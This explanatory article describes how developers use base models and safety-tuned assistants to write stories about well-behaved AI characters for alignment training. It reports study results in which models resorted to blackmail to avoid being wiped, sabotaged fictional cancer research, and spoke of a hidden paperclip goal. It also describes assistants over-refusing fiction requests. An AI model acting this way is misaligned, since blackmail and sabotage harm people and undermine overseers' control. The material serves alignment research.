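# Base models and safety-tuned assistants as writers of stories about AI characters

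## What are the two kinds of generator, and why have them write about AI characters?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Since 2025, several developers have trained such models on stories written by other models about an AI character who behaves well under pressure, hoping that the trained model will behave the same way. The model that writes the stories is the generator, the collection of stories is the story corpus, and the model trained on it is the target model. Developers have used two kinds of generator. A base model has had only the first and longest phase of training, on ordinary text, and it continues whatever document it is given. A safety-tuned assistant, such as the models behind Claude or ChatGPT, has been trained further to follow instructions, please the people who rate its answers, and decline harmful requests.

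### From predicting text to answering requests

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The probability of a whole document is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining runs this calculation over an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads, and adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that came next. To write, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with no training beyond pretraining is a base model.

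To predict fiction well, a model needs some grasp of the characters in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model made by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To produce such a passage, the model has to track what Linda doesn't know, what David wants and what sort of author would tell the story. Researchers call the characters that a model can simulate personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more exactly as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. A base model can continue text from a great many personas, both virtuous and dishonest.

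Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations in which a user's message gets a good reply, mark who is speaking, and continue next-token training on them, often scoring the model only on the reply. This trains the model to answer messages. Given the sentence "Write me a story about a lighthouse", a base model may well continue with a second writing exercise, since such sentences often appear in lists of exercises. After supervised fine-tuning, the model responds to the same sentence by writing the story.

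Preference training then changes which of the possible answers the assistant tends to give. Raters, who may be people or another model, compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers can fit a separate preference model to these judgments and use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to steer the assistant toward replies that the preference model scores highly. They can also train on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. A request for a story has thousands of acceptable answers, and this training shifts the assistant toward the ones raters tend to like.

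Refusal training consists mostly of examples included in the data for both of these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical open recipe for its experimental models. The fine-tuning conversations covered science, chat and instruction-following, along with some safety examples, and the preference pairs included further safety examples from the same sources. Most of the safety data concerned misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous capabilities, and it teaches the assistant to politely refuse some requests. Developers also test for over-refusal, in which an assistant turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Requests for fiction are likely examples, because a scene in which one character talks another into fraud shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help with fraud.

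According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one persona, called the Assistant, and users of the finished product mostly interact with that character. If this is right, the two generators' stories have different implied authors. A base model continues a story as whoever the opening suggests, such as a pulp novelist or a teenager on a fan-fiction site, while an assistant writes as the Assistant, doing a job for a user. Dearnaley (2024) argues in *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* that a capable model that simulates a fictional character also simulates an author who controls the character, so there are two sets of motives to worry about.

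### Why developers want the stories

Safety training can't cover every situation an assistant will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that where it has gaps, a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the expectations about how AIs behave that it absorbed from its pretraining text. Their main case is a fictional test in which an AI reads a company's email and learns that it is about to be wiped and that a man involved in the decision is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers considered three explanations: that training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, that training for other skills had generalized badly, or that safety training had not covered this kind of situation and the model had reverted to its prior. They favor the last, because nearly all their safety data at the time consisted of plain chat,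 without the tools the model had in the test. The model also behaved worse on a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The renaming result is good evidence that a model's conduct depends on which character it takes itself to be playing, but weaker evidence about where the bad conduct came from. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the likely source, but a model could learn blackmail just as well from a thriller about a cornered employee. Tice and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause, because they pretrained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Documents about well-behaved AIs led the models to make better choices. However, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little conflicting data later in training can undo such effects. In early tests reported in OpenAI's *How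 far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, such effects did not carry over to realistic chat and agent settings.

The existing supply of fictional AIs is poor in any case. Marks and colleagues point to the Terminator and to HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also describe an experiment in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover that no developer would plausibly have trained into it. Some traits that developers want, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, hardly appear in fiction, so someone has to write new characters who have them.

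Rules and sample conversations can also describe good conduct, but the argument for stories is that they have room for the reasons behind it. Kutasov and colleagues note that a narrator can report how a character weighs a decision and feels while making it, which a transcript of polite replies can't easily do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) adds evidence that models pick up this kind of material. After training on stories about human characters, some of whom showed their dislike of a task only through body language, assistants became less inclined to choose that task. They also took on more from characters who resembled them, such as helpful characters rather than dismissive ones. Developers therefore have to consider who displays the good behavior as well as what the behavior is.

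The usual way to train on such stories is synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF. Developers train the target model on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. The documents have no chat formatting. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which applies the method to compassion for animals, used raw text in nearly all its experiments. Developers generally do this training after pretraining and before post-training, and when they do, many call it alignment midtraining. They intend to change what the model predicts about how AIs in general behave before post-training teaches it to be one particular AI.

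### From a forum post to the laboratories

Dearnaley's January 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong contains the first detailed proposal for a corpus of this kind. Dearnaley argued that real people are rarely selfless enough to serve as role models for a powerful AI, so the role models would have to be fictional. LessWrong's tag page *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, opened the same day, described the aim as a corpus familiar enough that a short prompt could call up the whole pattern of behavior. Dearnaley imagined mostly human authors and estimated that a corpus of the length and quality he wanted would cost around $10 billion, roughly a hundred times the reported cost of training GPT-4.

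Language models made the idea affordable. In November 2025, Aaron Silverbook released five thousand AI-generated novels in *Silicon Morality Plays*, on behalf of the project Hyperstition AI. The novels retell public-domain plots with a helpful AI companion added. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with one. *Special Persona Training* (2026) describes a second corpus that followed within weeks, made up of forty thousand shorter stories about a benevolent, angel-like kind of being. The stories were written so that experimenters could train a model on them and then tell it that it was one of those beings.

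By then Anthropic was training on synthetic documents of its own. Marks and colleagues recommended stories of admirable AIs in February 2026, and in May Kutasov and colleagues described how the company made them. Their post describes both kinds of generator. A base model wrote the stories for an early experiment, and Claude wrote the much larger and more varied set of documents that came later. Also in May, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to documents that discuss a model's specification, the developer's account of how the model should behave. Minder and colleagues intervened earlier still, during pretraining, using short first-person reflections instead of stories.

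### What the generator has to deliver

Developers need a generator to write varied stories in varied prose, with correct conduct from the AI character and believable opposition, at an acceptable cost. These five requirements conflict with one another.

The AI character has to act as the developer specified, because the target model learns from lapses as readily as from good examples. Anthropic's instructions to its generator require that any quotes from Claude in a document agree with the company's constitution, its published account of Claude's values. Under Dearnaley's stricter rubric, the character never malfunctions, rebels, or makes a stupid mistake to advance the plot, and its nature never turns out to be the problem.

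The stories must also differ from one another, since the point is to reach situations that nobody listed in advance. If every honest AI in the corpus works in a hospital, the target model could link honesty to hospitals rather than to AIs in general. The second Hyperstition corpus varies the setting (Song Dynasty China, the Great Depression), the form (folk tale, journal) and the role of the angelic being. Each prompt also included random words and plot devices. It is less clear how much variety the target model needs. *Special Persona Training* reports, tentatively, that blunt and repetitive statements of the beings' goodness worked better than the stories.

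Then there is opposition. The persona selection model treats each piece of training text as evidence about what sort of character would act this way, and that gives a simple reason to want real temptations. What counts is the ratio

p(the character refuses | it is honest) / p(the character refuses | it is self-serving)

When the temptation is weak, an honest character and a self-serving one would both almost certainly refuse, so a refusal gives the model almost no evidence of the character's honesty. A strong temptation makes the self-serving character less likely to refuse, so the same refusal becomes informative. But good opposition is hard to write. Dearnaley conceded that a wise and very capable character cuts most plots short, and his rubric also forbids powerful adversaries of the same kind as the hero, to avoid supplying bad examples. This rules out the rogue AI, the antagonist with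 the most precedents in science fiction.

Varied plots do not guarantee varied prose. Silverbook borrowed existing plots because models that devised their own drifted toward a "homogenized and flavorless" product, but the writing still needed pages of advice about voice. Anthropic's prompt forbids a list of names that includes Chen, Sarah and Emily. Such details matter because SDF relies on documents that resemble pretraining text, which millions of people wrote. Minder and colleagues also include style in their definition of a persona, so a target model might in principle attribute the style of a uniform corpus to a single writer and learn little about AIs.

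Machine authors are cheap compared with Dearnaley's novelists, but not every draft is usable. If a draft costs c to write and f to check, and a share y of the drafts (the yield) passes the checks, each story in the corpus costs (c + f) / y. A cheap generator with a low yield can therefore cost more per story than an expensive one whose drafts nearly all pass. Strict checks on conduct lower the yield, and they may well reject the stories with the hardest temptations most often, because a filter can easily treat the tempter's argument as the story's message.

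### One premise, two tasks

Suppose a developer wants a story about an AI that runs a hospital's records. While merging duplicate files, the AI dropped a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. No one has been harmed yet. A records manager suggests that the AI quietly restore the allergy and alter the log so that the chart appears never to have been wrong. An inspection is coming, and the manager knows the inspectors will suspend the system if they hear of the error. The developer wants the AI to report its error instead.

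This premise might fail Dearnaley's rubric immediately, since the AI's mistake serves the plot. It fits Anthropic's approach better, because Kutasov and colleagues wanted stories in which the AI handles self-criticism and stays composed in hard conversations, which is easier to show when the AI has done something wrong.

A base model continues text and cannot take a premise as an instruction, so the developer has to supply the beginning of a document, perhaps a title and a first sentence such as "The records system at St. Brannock's had run for eleven years before it lost anything that mattered." This opening has to imply whatever the developer wants from the AI character. Kutasov and colleagues did this by opening with the constitution and then introducing the story as one that Claude had written in its spirit. A base model may continue the story with a confession or, just as plausibly,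 a cover-up. It may also finish the scene in two paragraphs and begin a review of the book.

An assistant receives the premise as a request to write a thousand words in which the AI discovers its error, the manager offers to hide it, and the AI reports it anyway. The request specifies the ending, and the assistant will usually write it. Post-training affects everything the request leaves open, including how much the AI fears suspension, how the last paragraph sounds, and above all what the manager says. For the scene to work, the manager needs a good argument for falsifying medical records, and the assistant has to write that argument after training that rewarded agreeable answers and taught it to avoid harm.

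## How do you get a base model to write about a good AI, and where does it go wrong?

Document framing means giving a base model the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the wanted text. Turning an assistant prompt into such an opening can take little rewording. In *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* (2024), a hobbyist had assistants and base models write the same scene, in which a wounded cultist stumbles into a ghost town. The request to the assistants began "Write me the opening chapter of a Grimdark trilogy". For the base models, the hobbyist reworded the request as a description, "This is an opening chapter of a Grimdark trilogy", and added a chapter heading after it.

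The description works because chapters usually follow text of that sort. Many kinds of document could contain a given opening, and a base model's predictions behave roughly like an average over them:

p(story | opening) = Σ p(kind | opening) × p(story | opening, kind)

The sum runs over kinds of document. Pretraining fixes how each kind tends to continue, but the developer can change which kinds are likely by changing the opening. The hospital story opens with a records system that "had run for eleven years before it lost anything that mattered". On its own, that line could begin a literary short story, a thriller or a magazine feature on medical errors. If a third of documents that open this way went on to describe a cover-up, about a third of the model's continuations would too.

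### Anthropic's prompt, part by part

Kutasov and colleagues published the prompt used to generate the stories in their early experiment. It has three slots for the developer to fill: Claude's constitution (labeled "model spec" in the prompt), a word count and a title.

The prompt first introduces the constitution as Anthropic's account of how Claude thinks and behaves, then includes it in full. Base models tend to reuse the vocabulary and ideas of the preceding text, so after many pages on honesty and human oversight, they are more likely to write a character who reasons in those terms. The constitution alone would be a poor way to start a story, because documents like it are usually followed by more policy, a list of revisions or a page of questions and answers.

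According to the next sentence, Anthropic trained Claude to understand the specification deeply and then asked for stories about superintelligent AI. The document should therefore continue with a story, which will probably agree with the specification because its supposed author knows the specification well. But the word "superintelligent" could make the wrong plots more likely, since a lot of writing about superintelligent AI is about how it might kill everyone. The word also doesn't suit a modest character like the hospital's records system.

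The prompt then says it will be followed by one story of a stated length. Base models follow word counts only loosely, but 500 words makes a single scene with a quick resolution more likely, and 5,000 leaves room for subplots. The prompt also presents the story as one that Anthropic is sharing with readers. Companies don't usually publish their worst samples, so this should make competent prose more likely.

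The prompt has one more sentence before the title, a request that readers notice how the AI in the story "inhabits and embodies the model spec". This is the closest thing in the prompt to an instruction. People seldom introduce a story with a remark that the story contradicts, as it would if the AI seized a power station, so the sentence makes it less likely that the AI will behave badly.

The title and a blank line end the introduction. Without them, the model could easily continue the commentary and praise the story without writing it. After a title, the most likely next word is the first word of the story. The title also has to supply the premise, since the constitution is the same every time and a word count doesn't suggest a plot. Given the title "The Penicillin Entry", the model would probably set the story in a hospital, but it wouldn't include the manager's offer or the coming inspection.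 A developer who needs those details has to include them in the opening, perhaps as a back-cover blurb.

This design is odd because the main attraction of a base model is that it can write as many different people, and the prompt attributes every story to a single author, who is an assistant. If the pretraining text included fiction by assistants, the model may well reproduce their habits along with their values, which would make the stories less varied. There is a rationale for it, since on Dearnaley's view the motives of a simulated author matter as well as those of the character, and the constitution describes Claude's motives at length. A developer who cared more about variety could credit the stories to human writers, for instance by presenting each as an entry in an anthology whose editor admires the AI's honesty, though that would probably loosen the tie to the constitution. Kutasov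 and colleagues report results for only one framing, so it's hard to know how much variety theirs lost.

### Examples, sampling and selection

Developers can also put finished stories into the opening, with a title before each and a marker line after it, and finish with a new title. Base models follow patterns like this very closely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of base models that had memorized test questions, gave each model several solved problems and then an unsolved one. The models answered it and then wrote more problems and solutions in the same format. For fiction, this suggests that three examples with proper endings make a fourth complete story much more likely. The model may also copy whatever the examples share, such as a widowed engineer or a last line about the dawn. Drawing different examples from a large pool for each story reduces this problem.

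Two settings affect how the program draws each token. Temperature changes how strongly the draws favor likely tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program draws it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the records manager has just made the offer, and the model gives 60% to a word that leads to a refusal, 30% to one that leads to a delay and 10% to one that leads to agreement. At T = 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%. The lower temperature helps here only because refusal was already the most likely outcome. In a story where agreement was most likely, the same setting would produce more cover-ups.

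Truncated sampling guards against rare mistakes. A base model spreads a little probability over thousands of tokens that make no sense in context, such as a scrap of web code. If each draw had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the story, a story of 1,300 tokens (about 1,000 words) would come out intact only about 27% of the time. Top-k sampling removes the risk by drawing only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.95. That set shrinks when the next word is nearly certain and grows when many words would fit, which suits fiction better than a fixed k. Either method will sometimes exclude a surprising word that would have improved the sentence.

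Finally, developers can generate many stories and keep few. If a share y of the drafts is usable, the chance of getting at least one usable story from n drafts is 1 − (1 − y)ⁿ, which is 89% for ten drafts when y is 20%. An advantage over low temperature is that a filter that only accepts or rejects stories keeps strange good ones as common, relative to ordinary good ones, as they were in the model's own output. This holds only if the filter judges conduct alone, since one that also scores quality may well reject the strange stories. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the essayist Gwern suggests novelty search, which instead favors outputs that are unlike earlier ones.

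### Drift, repetition and missing endings

Pretraining doesn't make a base model stick to a premise. Every sentence the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue, and after a few pages the recent sentences may predict the next one better than the premise does. Suppose the hospital story mentions the records manager's divorce in passing. A page later, the story may be about the divorce, with the penicillin allergy still missing from the chart. The result might be good fiction, but it isn't the story about confessing an error that the developer wanted.

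In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) addressed drift with further training. They had models summarize about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, by chapter and as a whole. Then they trained a model to work in reverse, expanding a request into an outline, the outline into finer plans, and the plans into the original author's prose. The plan stays in the model's context while it writes. A model trained this way is no longer strictly a base model, although the prose it learned from is human. Zierstek and colleagues still list two open problems, consistency over long texts and how well the model follows its own plan.

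Repetition is a mechanical failure that reinforces itself. In ordinary text, a sentence that has appeared twice in a row is often part of a refrain or a form, so the model gives a third appearance a higher probability than it gave the second. By the fifth or sixth, the model is very unlikely to write anything else. Low temperatures make these loops more common, because the next token of the repeated sentence soon becomes the most likely one at every step. Developers can penalize tokens that have already appeared, but a story has to reuse its hero's name and words like "the", so a strong penalty damages the prose. It's usually easier to detect loops with a simple program and discard those drafts before a more expensive judge evaluates them.

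Endings are difficult for a related reason. Pretraining text is full of excerpts, first chapters and pages that break off, so where a base model stops has little to do with whether the plot is over. It may stop in the middle of the manager's speech. It may also finish the story and continue into an author's note, readers' comments or another story. Anthropic's prompt allows for this kind of continuation, since a company that shares a story might well discuss it afterward.

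*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an extreme case of a base model writing past the end of its task. The researchers had deliberately turned off every stopping rule. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, solved one programming exercise and then wrote out the next four from the same test, in order, including a typo from the original. Developers of a story generator can cut the text at a marker line, which removes whatever comes after the story but can't supply a missing ending. A base model may also copy published fiction, just as this one copied the exercises, so a filter should check for that too.

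### When the AI character turns bad

A story can avoid all of these faults and still be useless because the AI character turns bad. In plenty of fiction about AI, the machine is helpful in the first act so that its betrayal shocks the reader in the third. A calm opening about a trusted hospital system might therefore make a betrayal more likely. The risk also grows with length. If each scene had a 5% chance of the AI turning bad, a ten-scene story would avoid this only about 60% of the time. A turn is also hard to reverse, because once the AI has told one lie, more lies are consistent with its character.

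It's unclear how often base models do this, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many of their base model's stories went wrong. The closest evidence is their renaming test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario, either as Claude or under a randomly chosen name. The model misbehaved fairly often as Claude and much more often under the other names. They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on its pretraining prior.

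That test differs from a base model writing fiction, because Sonnet 4 had already gone through safety training and was choosing actions in a simulated job, whereas an author narrates what a character does. The test also compared names, and safety training could have improved the model's conduct mainly when it was called Claude. That would produce a gap even if pretraining had left the model with fairly neutral expectations about AIs. A base model has had no safety training, so its stories might show a smaller gap or none. A direct and inexpensive experiment would be to sample a few thousand stories from a base model, vary the AI's name and count the betrayals. In the meantime, it seems wise not to name the character after a fictional AI villain such as HAL.

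### What a low yield costs

Each of these failures lowers the yield. Anthropic's early experiment used 14 million tokens of stories, and training on them did improve the model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't report the yield or sampling settings for these stories, so the rates here are illustrative. At a yield of 20%, a developer has to generate 70 million tokens to end up with 14 million, which is about 4.5 times the 15.6 million needed at a yield of 90%.

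For a corpus of this size, writing the extra drafts probably matters less than checking them. Anthropic's later stories averaged about 2,500 tokens each (roughly 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens). At that length, 14 million tokens is 5,600 stories, which would require checking 28,000 drafts at a 20% yield or about 6,200 at a 90% yield. Quick tests for loops and missing endings can remove many of the bad drafts early, but judging whether the AI character behaved well throughout is slow.

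A low yield also lets more bad stories into the corpus, because filters make mistakes. If a filter accepts every good draft and 5% of the bad ones, about one accepted story in 180 is bad when 90% of the drafts are good, but one in six is bad when only 20% are good. This is probably a stronger objection to a low-yield generator than the price of its tokens.

### How "base" is a base model?

The case for using a base model assumes that its prose comes from the many people who wrote its pretraining text, which is less true than it used to be. Assistants' writing is now common on the web, and developers deliberately add conversations and instructions to pretraining. Arcee AI's announcement *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases were trained on some instruction data. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add it in the later phases of pretraining.

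*Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* found traces of this in 2024. It measured the probabilities for the next token after the prompt about the cultist, which broke off just before the character's name. In most of the base models, the top candidate had a probability of no more than 4%. In the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it had 28%, and the assistant version was similarly lopsided. Meta's Llama base models, from the second generation on, often favored an opening square bracket, which led to the word "name" as a placeholder, something common in machine-written templates but not in novels. In Llama 3.1, the bracket was the top candidate.

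The author concluded that Qwen's model was not a true base model, but one token in one scene is thin evidence for that. The prompt also called the sun a "merciless beast", purple prose that reads as if an assistant wrote it. A model trained on plenty of assistant fiction might have continued in that style, but written quite differently after a better sentence. Even in that case, the model had already learned the assistant's habits, and the prompt brought them out.

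For people who want to avoid this, Arcee AI released Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from partway through training. It stops after 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data and before annealing, the final stretch of pretraining in which developers shrink the updates to the parameters. It should therefore have no chat habits, but its training data still included a lot of machine-written text. Arcee AI reports that the dataset for the full 17-trillion-token run included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it existing text that models had rephrased. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so unless some of the synthetic text went unused, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

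Zierstek and colleagues ran into the problem while building their fiction model from Ministral 3 14B Base. They blamed some of the failures on leftover instruction-style training and raised the possibility of moving to an older base model. An older model was trained on less assistant text, but it usually writes less well, and one from before 2023 would have no information about Claude beyond what's in the prompt.

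### Which base models can outsiders get?

Anthropic can use its own base models, but everyone else depends on what companies release. Raschka (2026) remarks in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that many companies now share only their fine-tuned models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published Kimi-K2-Base alongside an earlier model, but its announcement of a much larger successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed only one planned download and no base version. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model in December and introduced it as an agentic reasoning model for software and office work.

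Companies still release strong base models. DeepSeek offers V4-Pro-Base, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters take up about one byte each, so the weights alone need around 1.6 terabytes of memory, more than a single ordinary server can hold. V4-Flash-Base, at 284 billion parameters, is far easier to run. Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu also have public base models, though there is a reason to be careful with Baidu's. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in one well-known programming test together with their solutions, compared with 9% for V4-Flash-Base. The gap shows how much pretraining data can differ between models labelled "base", though it is little evidence about the fiction ERNIE writes.

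TrueBase, which Arcee AI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, is the obvious choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid instruction data. The European Open Source AI Index lists smaller models with unusually open development, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, added five more base models in November 2026, but the largest, according to its *Introducing Olmicro*, has 2.7 billion parameters, which is probably too few for good fiction.

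Prelude 9B, which the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released in December 2026, comes with checkpoints from throughout its training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the consortium has published the data for the main phase of training but is still preparing the data for the final phase. Instruction data usually enters late, so a developer of stories would most want to inspect the missing part. Until it appears, the developer can compare the final model with a checkpoint from before the final phase. The cultist test is a quick way to do that, preferably with a few dozen different openings, since a model that puts a quarter of its probability on one name will repeat that name across the corpus.

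## How are assistants made to write these stories at scale?

An assistant will write the hospital story, including the confession, when a developer asks for it. But if a developer makes the same request ten thousand times, many of the stories will be nearly identical, so developers write programs that assemble a new request for each document. They often have an assistant write the parts of these requests too. Anthropic, Hyperstition AI, and Tice and colleagues have each published enough about their pipelines to show how this works. Their prompts are also evidence of assistants' habits, because people usually forbid a fault only after they have seen it.

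### Anthropic's five layers

Kutasov and colleagues call their design a fanout. Claude names broad types of document, divides each into narrower ones and writes several documents for each of those. It then revises and scores the drafts. They aim to produce the sort of text that a model in full agreement with Claude's constitution might have read during pretraining. Stories about AI are one of many document types.

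Every layer includes the same preamble, so that Claude knows the purpose of the whole project while it works on one part. The documents should look realistic but contain no facts about the world beyond those in the constitution, because the target model could learn an invented fact as easily as a true one. Claude therefore has to leave out dates, links, authors' names and experts with credentials. The preamble also includes an instruction to vary the tone, so that some documents are neutral about the constitution or even critical of it.

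In the first layer, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. In the second, it splits each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes. A fiction subtype might be a ghost story set in a rural clinic.

The third layer produces the drafts. Claude gets a subtype and the full constitution, and it can write several documents within one context window, which Kutasov and colleagues do for variety. Claude can see the first document when it starts the second and avoid repeating it, whereas separate requests might all start from the same idea. A blog post may quote the constitution, but a science fiction story shouldn't mention it, so the AI character has to show the values without citing them.

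The tree limits how much Claude can repeat itself, but some repetition probably remains. Anthropic's full mix of documents came to more than 300 million tokens. If all of it had come from a single tree with 5,000 subtypes, in documents of 2,500 tokens each, Claude would have written more than 24 documents for every subtype, such as ghost stories set in rural clinics.

The drafting prompt bans the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. A ban like this works only up to a point, because Claude then uses other names more often. If the banned names had accounted for half of all characters, and Claude kept choosing among the rest in the old proportions, every other name would become twice as common. Drawing names at random from a long list and putting them in the request would probably work better.

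The rule that quotes from Claude must agree with the constitution also applies to summaries and to other real AI models, because Claude could learn from a bad example that it behaves that way. The rule's wording covers only real models, so an invented AI, like the one in the hospital story, could hesitate or even lie without breaking it, although such a story might still fail the later checks.

In the fourth layer, a new instance of Claude lists each draft's problems and then writes a better version, or copies the draft if it finds nothing wrong. Its instructions seem to address faults in earlier drafts or reviews. Kutasov and colleagues warn it that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice. They also tell it to write as a third party discussing Claude and to be suspicious of detailed claims about real people and events. In the fifth layer, Claude scores each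 document for consistency with the constitution, and the developers keep those with high scores. Kutasov and colleagues don't report the cutoff or how many documents passed.

They also don't state which model wrote the later set of about 12,000 stories meant to show good psychological health, or whether those stories went through all five layers. Claude is the most likely author, since it wrote most of their other data. But a reader still can't treat the early and later stories as a comparison between a base model and an assistant.

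### What a second reading is worth

The best evidence for rewriting comes from a different dataset, in which users bring Claude an ethical dilemma and Claude advises them. Claude drafted and rewrote the user's message, then drafted a reply and rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. A model trained on the finished conversations misbehaved about 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests. The rate was 2% when the researchers skipped rewriting the user's message, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% when they skipped rewriting the reply.

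That is a large effect from one extra step, but it may not carry over to stories. Nearly everything in a reply is the assistant's own conduct, so moving all of it closer to the constitution does no harm. A story also contains other characters, such as the records manager, and a reviewer that tries to make the whole document "as aligned as possible" could easily weaken the manager's argument while improving the AI's confession.

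A new instance of Claude has no memory of writing the draft, but it has the same training and so probably the same blind spots. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar problem when they filtered training conversations with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This gave worse results than using an ordinary model as judge. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good conduct in those situations.

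Human judges can also miss a story's message. In the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a reader quoted Gwern on an AI-written fiction contest that Hyperstition AI ran. Gwern found that many of the stories were hidden allegories about powerless AIs who deserve more autonomy, and that most of the judges hadn't noticed. A scorer that checks only whether the characters behave well would probably pass such a story.

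Some habits are easier to catch because a developer can describe them. For the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a list of complaints about the users it had invented. The users opened with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name, and wrote long, well-organized messages with far more background than a real person would give. The records manager in an unrevised hospital story might well talk the same way, neatly setting out the inspection date and the consequences of failing.

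### Hyperstition's borrowed plots

In the funding proposal *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook estimated that training sets contain about a billion words of science fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. That leaves 300 million words about good AIs. A 100,000-word book cost a few dollars to generate, so 3,000 books would double that amount for around $7,000. The word counts are loose guesses, but at a few dollars per book, one person with a $5,000 grant could attempt a corpus of novels.

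Writing the stories was harder than paying for them. Silverbook's first report, on an initial batch of 500, describes faults that appear mainly at novel length. The models dropped plot threads and confused characters' names, and the phrase "the words hung between them" could turn up a dozen times in one book. Silverbook's team responded by giving the models many pages of writing advice, making them plan the plot step by step, and adding editing passes for consistency. They also had the models read the team's own fiction and try to imitate its voice. They sometimes switched models mid-book to use each one's strengths. Grok, for instance, wrote sex scenes that Claude wouldn't. Silverbook still judged the results only half-decent.

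For the full set of 5,000, Silverbook also supplied the plots. One reason was that models were bad at ending stories at the right point. They didn't keep track of how much tension had built up or which questions they had raised, such as where a missing letter had gone. A borrowed plot already contains the answers to such questions. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had sent in about 200 ideas, but most were premises without a worked-out beginning, middle and end.

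Silverbook got about 2,000 of the plot outlines by asking Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT for beat-by-beat summaries of popular public-domain books. Their summaries were sometimes confused, so the other 3,000 outlines came from WikiPlots, a collection of existing plot summaries. Each request also included three storytelling conventions, drawn at random from the website TV Tropes, for the model to work into the plot. Tice and colleagues count 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens in the finished corpus, or nearly 170,000 tokens per text.

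Borrowing a plot solves the problem of structure, but most borrowed plots are already complete without an AI, so they will leave the AI character in a supporting role. In *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck decides whether to turn in Jim. An AI companion can advise him or cheer him on, but if the AI makes the decision, the plot is no longer Twain's. The target model has probably also seen many of these plots during pretraining, so it learns little that's new from much of each novel. One commenter on Silverbook's post doubted that recycling old plots was the best method, but conceded that it was the cheapest one that worked.

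### Forty thousand stories from a list of ingredients

The second Hyperstition corpus dropped the borrowed plots and gave a more central role to the angelic being that stands in for the AI. For each story, a program filled in a template by drawing from lists of 16 forms (from fable to journal entry), about 40 roles for the being, and well over 200 settings (including the Phoenician ports, Weimar Berlin and Lagos in the 2040s). It also drew three principles of good conduct, a challenge, a tone and a level of stakes. Each story ran to about 10,000 words, a length at which a model is less likely to lose track of the plot.

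Forms, roles and settings alone allow at least 16 × 40 × 200 = 128,000 combinations, more than three times the number of stories. But a program that picks ingredients at random doesn't check whether they fit together. One principle requires the beings to present themselves honestly as artificial, while the template forbids any mention of AI and any explanation of what the beings are. Another forbids them to claim a physical body, which is awkward for a traveling companion or a healer's aide. An assistant will usually write something even when the request contradicts itself, probably by ignoring part of it without saying so, so the developer can't assume that every ingredient in the prompt is in the story.

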